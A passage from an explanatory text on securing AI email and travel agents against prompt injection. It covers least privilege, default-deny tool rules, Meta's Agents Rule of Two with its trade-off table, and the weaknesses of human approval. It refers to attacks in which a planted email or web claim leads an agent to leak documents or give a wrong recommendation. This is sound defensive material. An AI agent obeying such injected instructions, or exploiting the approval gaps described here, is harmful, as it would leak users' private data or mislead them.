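The oldest remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. An agent that sorts email needs to read and label messages, but not to delete them or open the firm's payroll files. The operator can also grant access for a single task and withdraw it afterwards.

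Under *default denial*, the software refuses every tool call that no rule allows. The people writing the rules then only have to list the actions the agent's work requires, instead of anticipating everything an attacker might try. Priya's firm might let the agent read and label any message, forward invoices to listed addresses, and do nothing else without approval. The rules have to be narrow. In auto mode, Anthropic suspends users' broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

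These limits work even when the model obeys the attacker, as the rule allowing only approved addresses did in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

Limits also affect the alert threshold. In the cost example above, the best threshold at $20,000 a miss produced 10,000 false alerts. If narrower permissions reduced the cost of a miss to $100, the best threshold would produce only 10 false alerts, and the total cost would fall from $70,000 to $2,050. An operator with too many false alerts may gain more from removing a permission than from buying a better detector.

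#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide which permissions can go together. It lists three properties:

- **A.** The agent can process untrusted content.
- **B.** The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** The agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. The inbox attack on tax documents needed all three: the stranger's email, access to the documents, and the ability to send them.

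An email agent normally has all three as well. Meta suggests different ways to remove one, and each takes something away from the user.

| Property to remove | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Let the agent read email only from trusted senders | Help with messages from new customers |
| B | Run the agent without private data, for example in a test environment | Most of what an email agent is for |
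| C | Let it send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person checks the draft | Replies to strangers without a delay |

For Priya's agent, the third option is probably the best. The first would not have stopped Tom's email, because Tom is a trusted sender.

An agent can change its combination of capabilities during a session, but the order matters. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent must not regain that ability in the same session, because its context may still contain an instruction from the web.

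#### What these limits cost and leave open

One objection to strict limits is that people want agents because they can do all three things. An assistant that books a trip has to read strangers' web pages, use the traveller's details and make the booking. Strict limits can also block steps that nobody foresaw, as several did in AgentDyn.

Meta calls for supervision of such agents, usually by a person who approves each action. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that this is a weak safeguard if the requests are frequent. Meta also warns that users may confirm blindly, and acknowledges that human approval is poorly suited to background tasks. It is investigating whether AI reviewers could approve actions instead. Human approval is more likely to help if the agent asks for it only at rare and important steps, such as the final payment for the trip.

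Meta also says the rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answer. An agent that reads web pages and private notes but can only reply to its user satisfies the rule, yet a planted claim can still lead it to recommend the wrong hotel.

The operator can reduce this risk by limiting what people do based on an answer. Priya's firm could require staff to take bank details from its own supplier records, never from an agent's summary. Then a false account number in a summary could not redirect a payment, even if neither the detector nor Priya noticed it.
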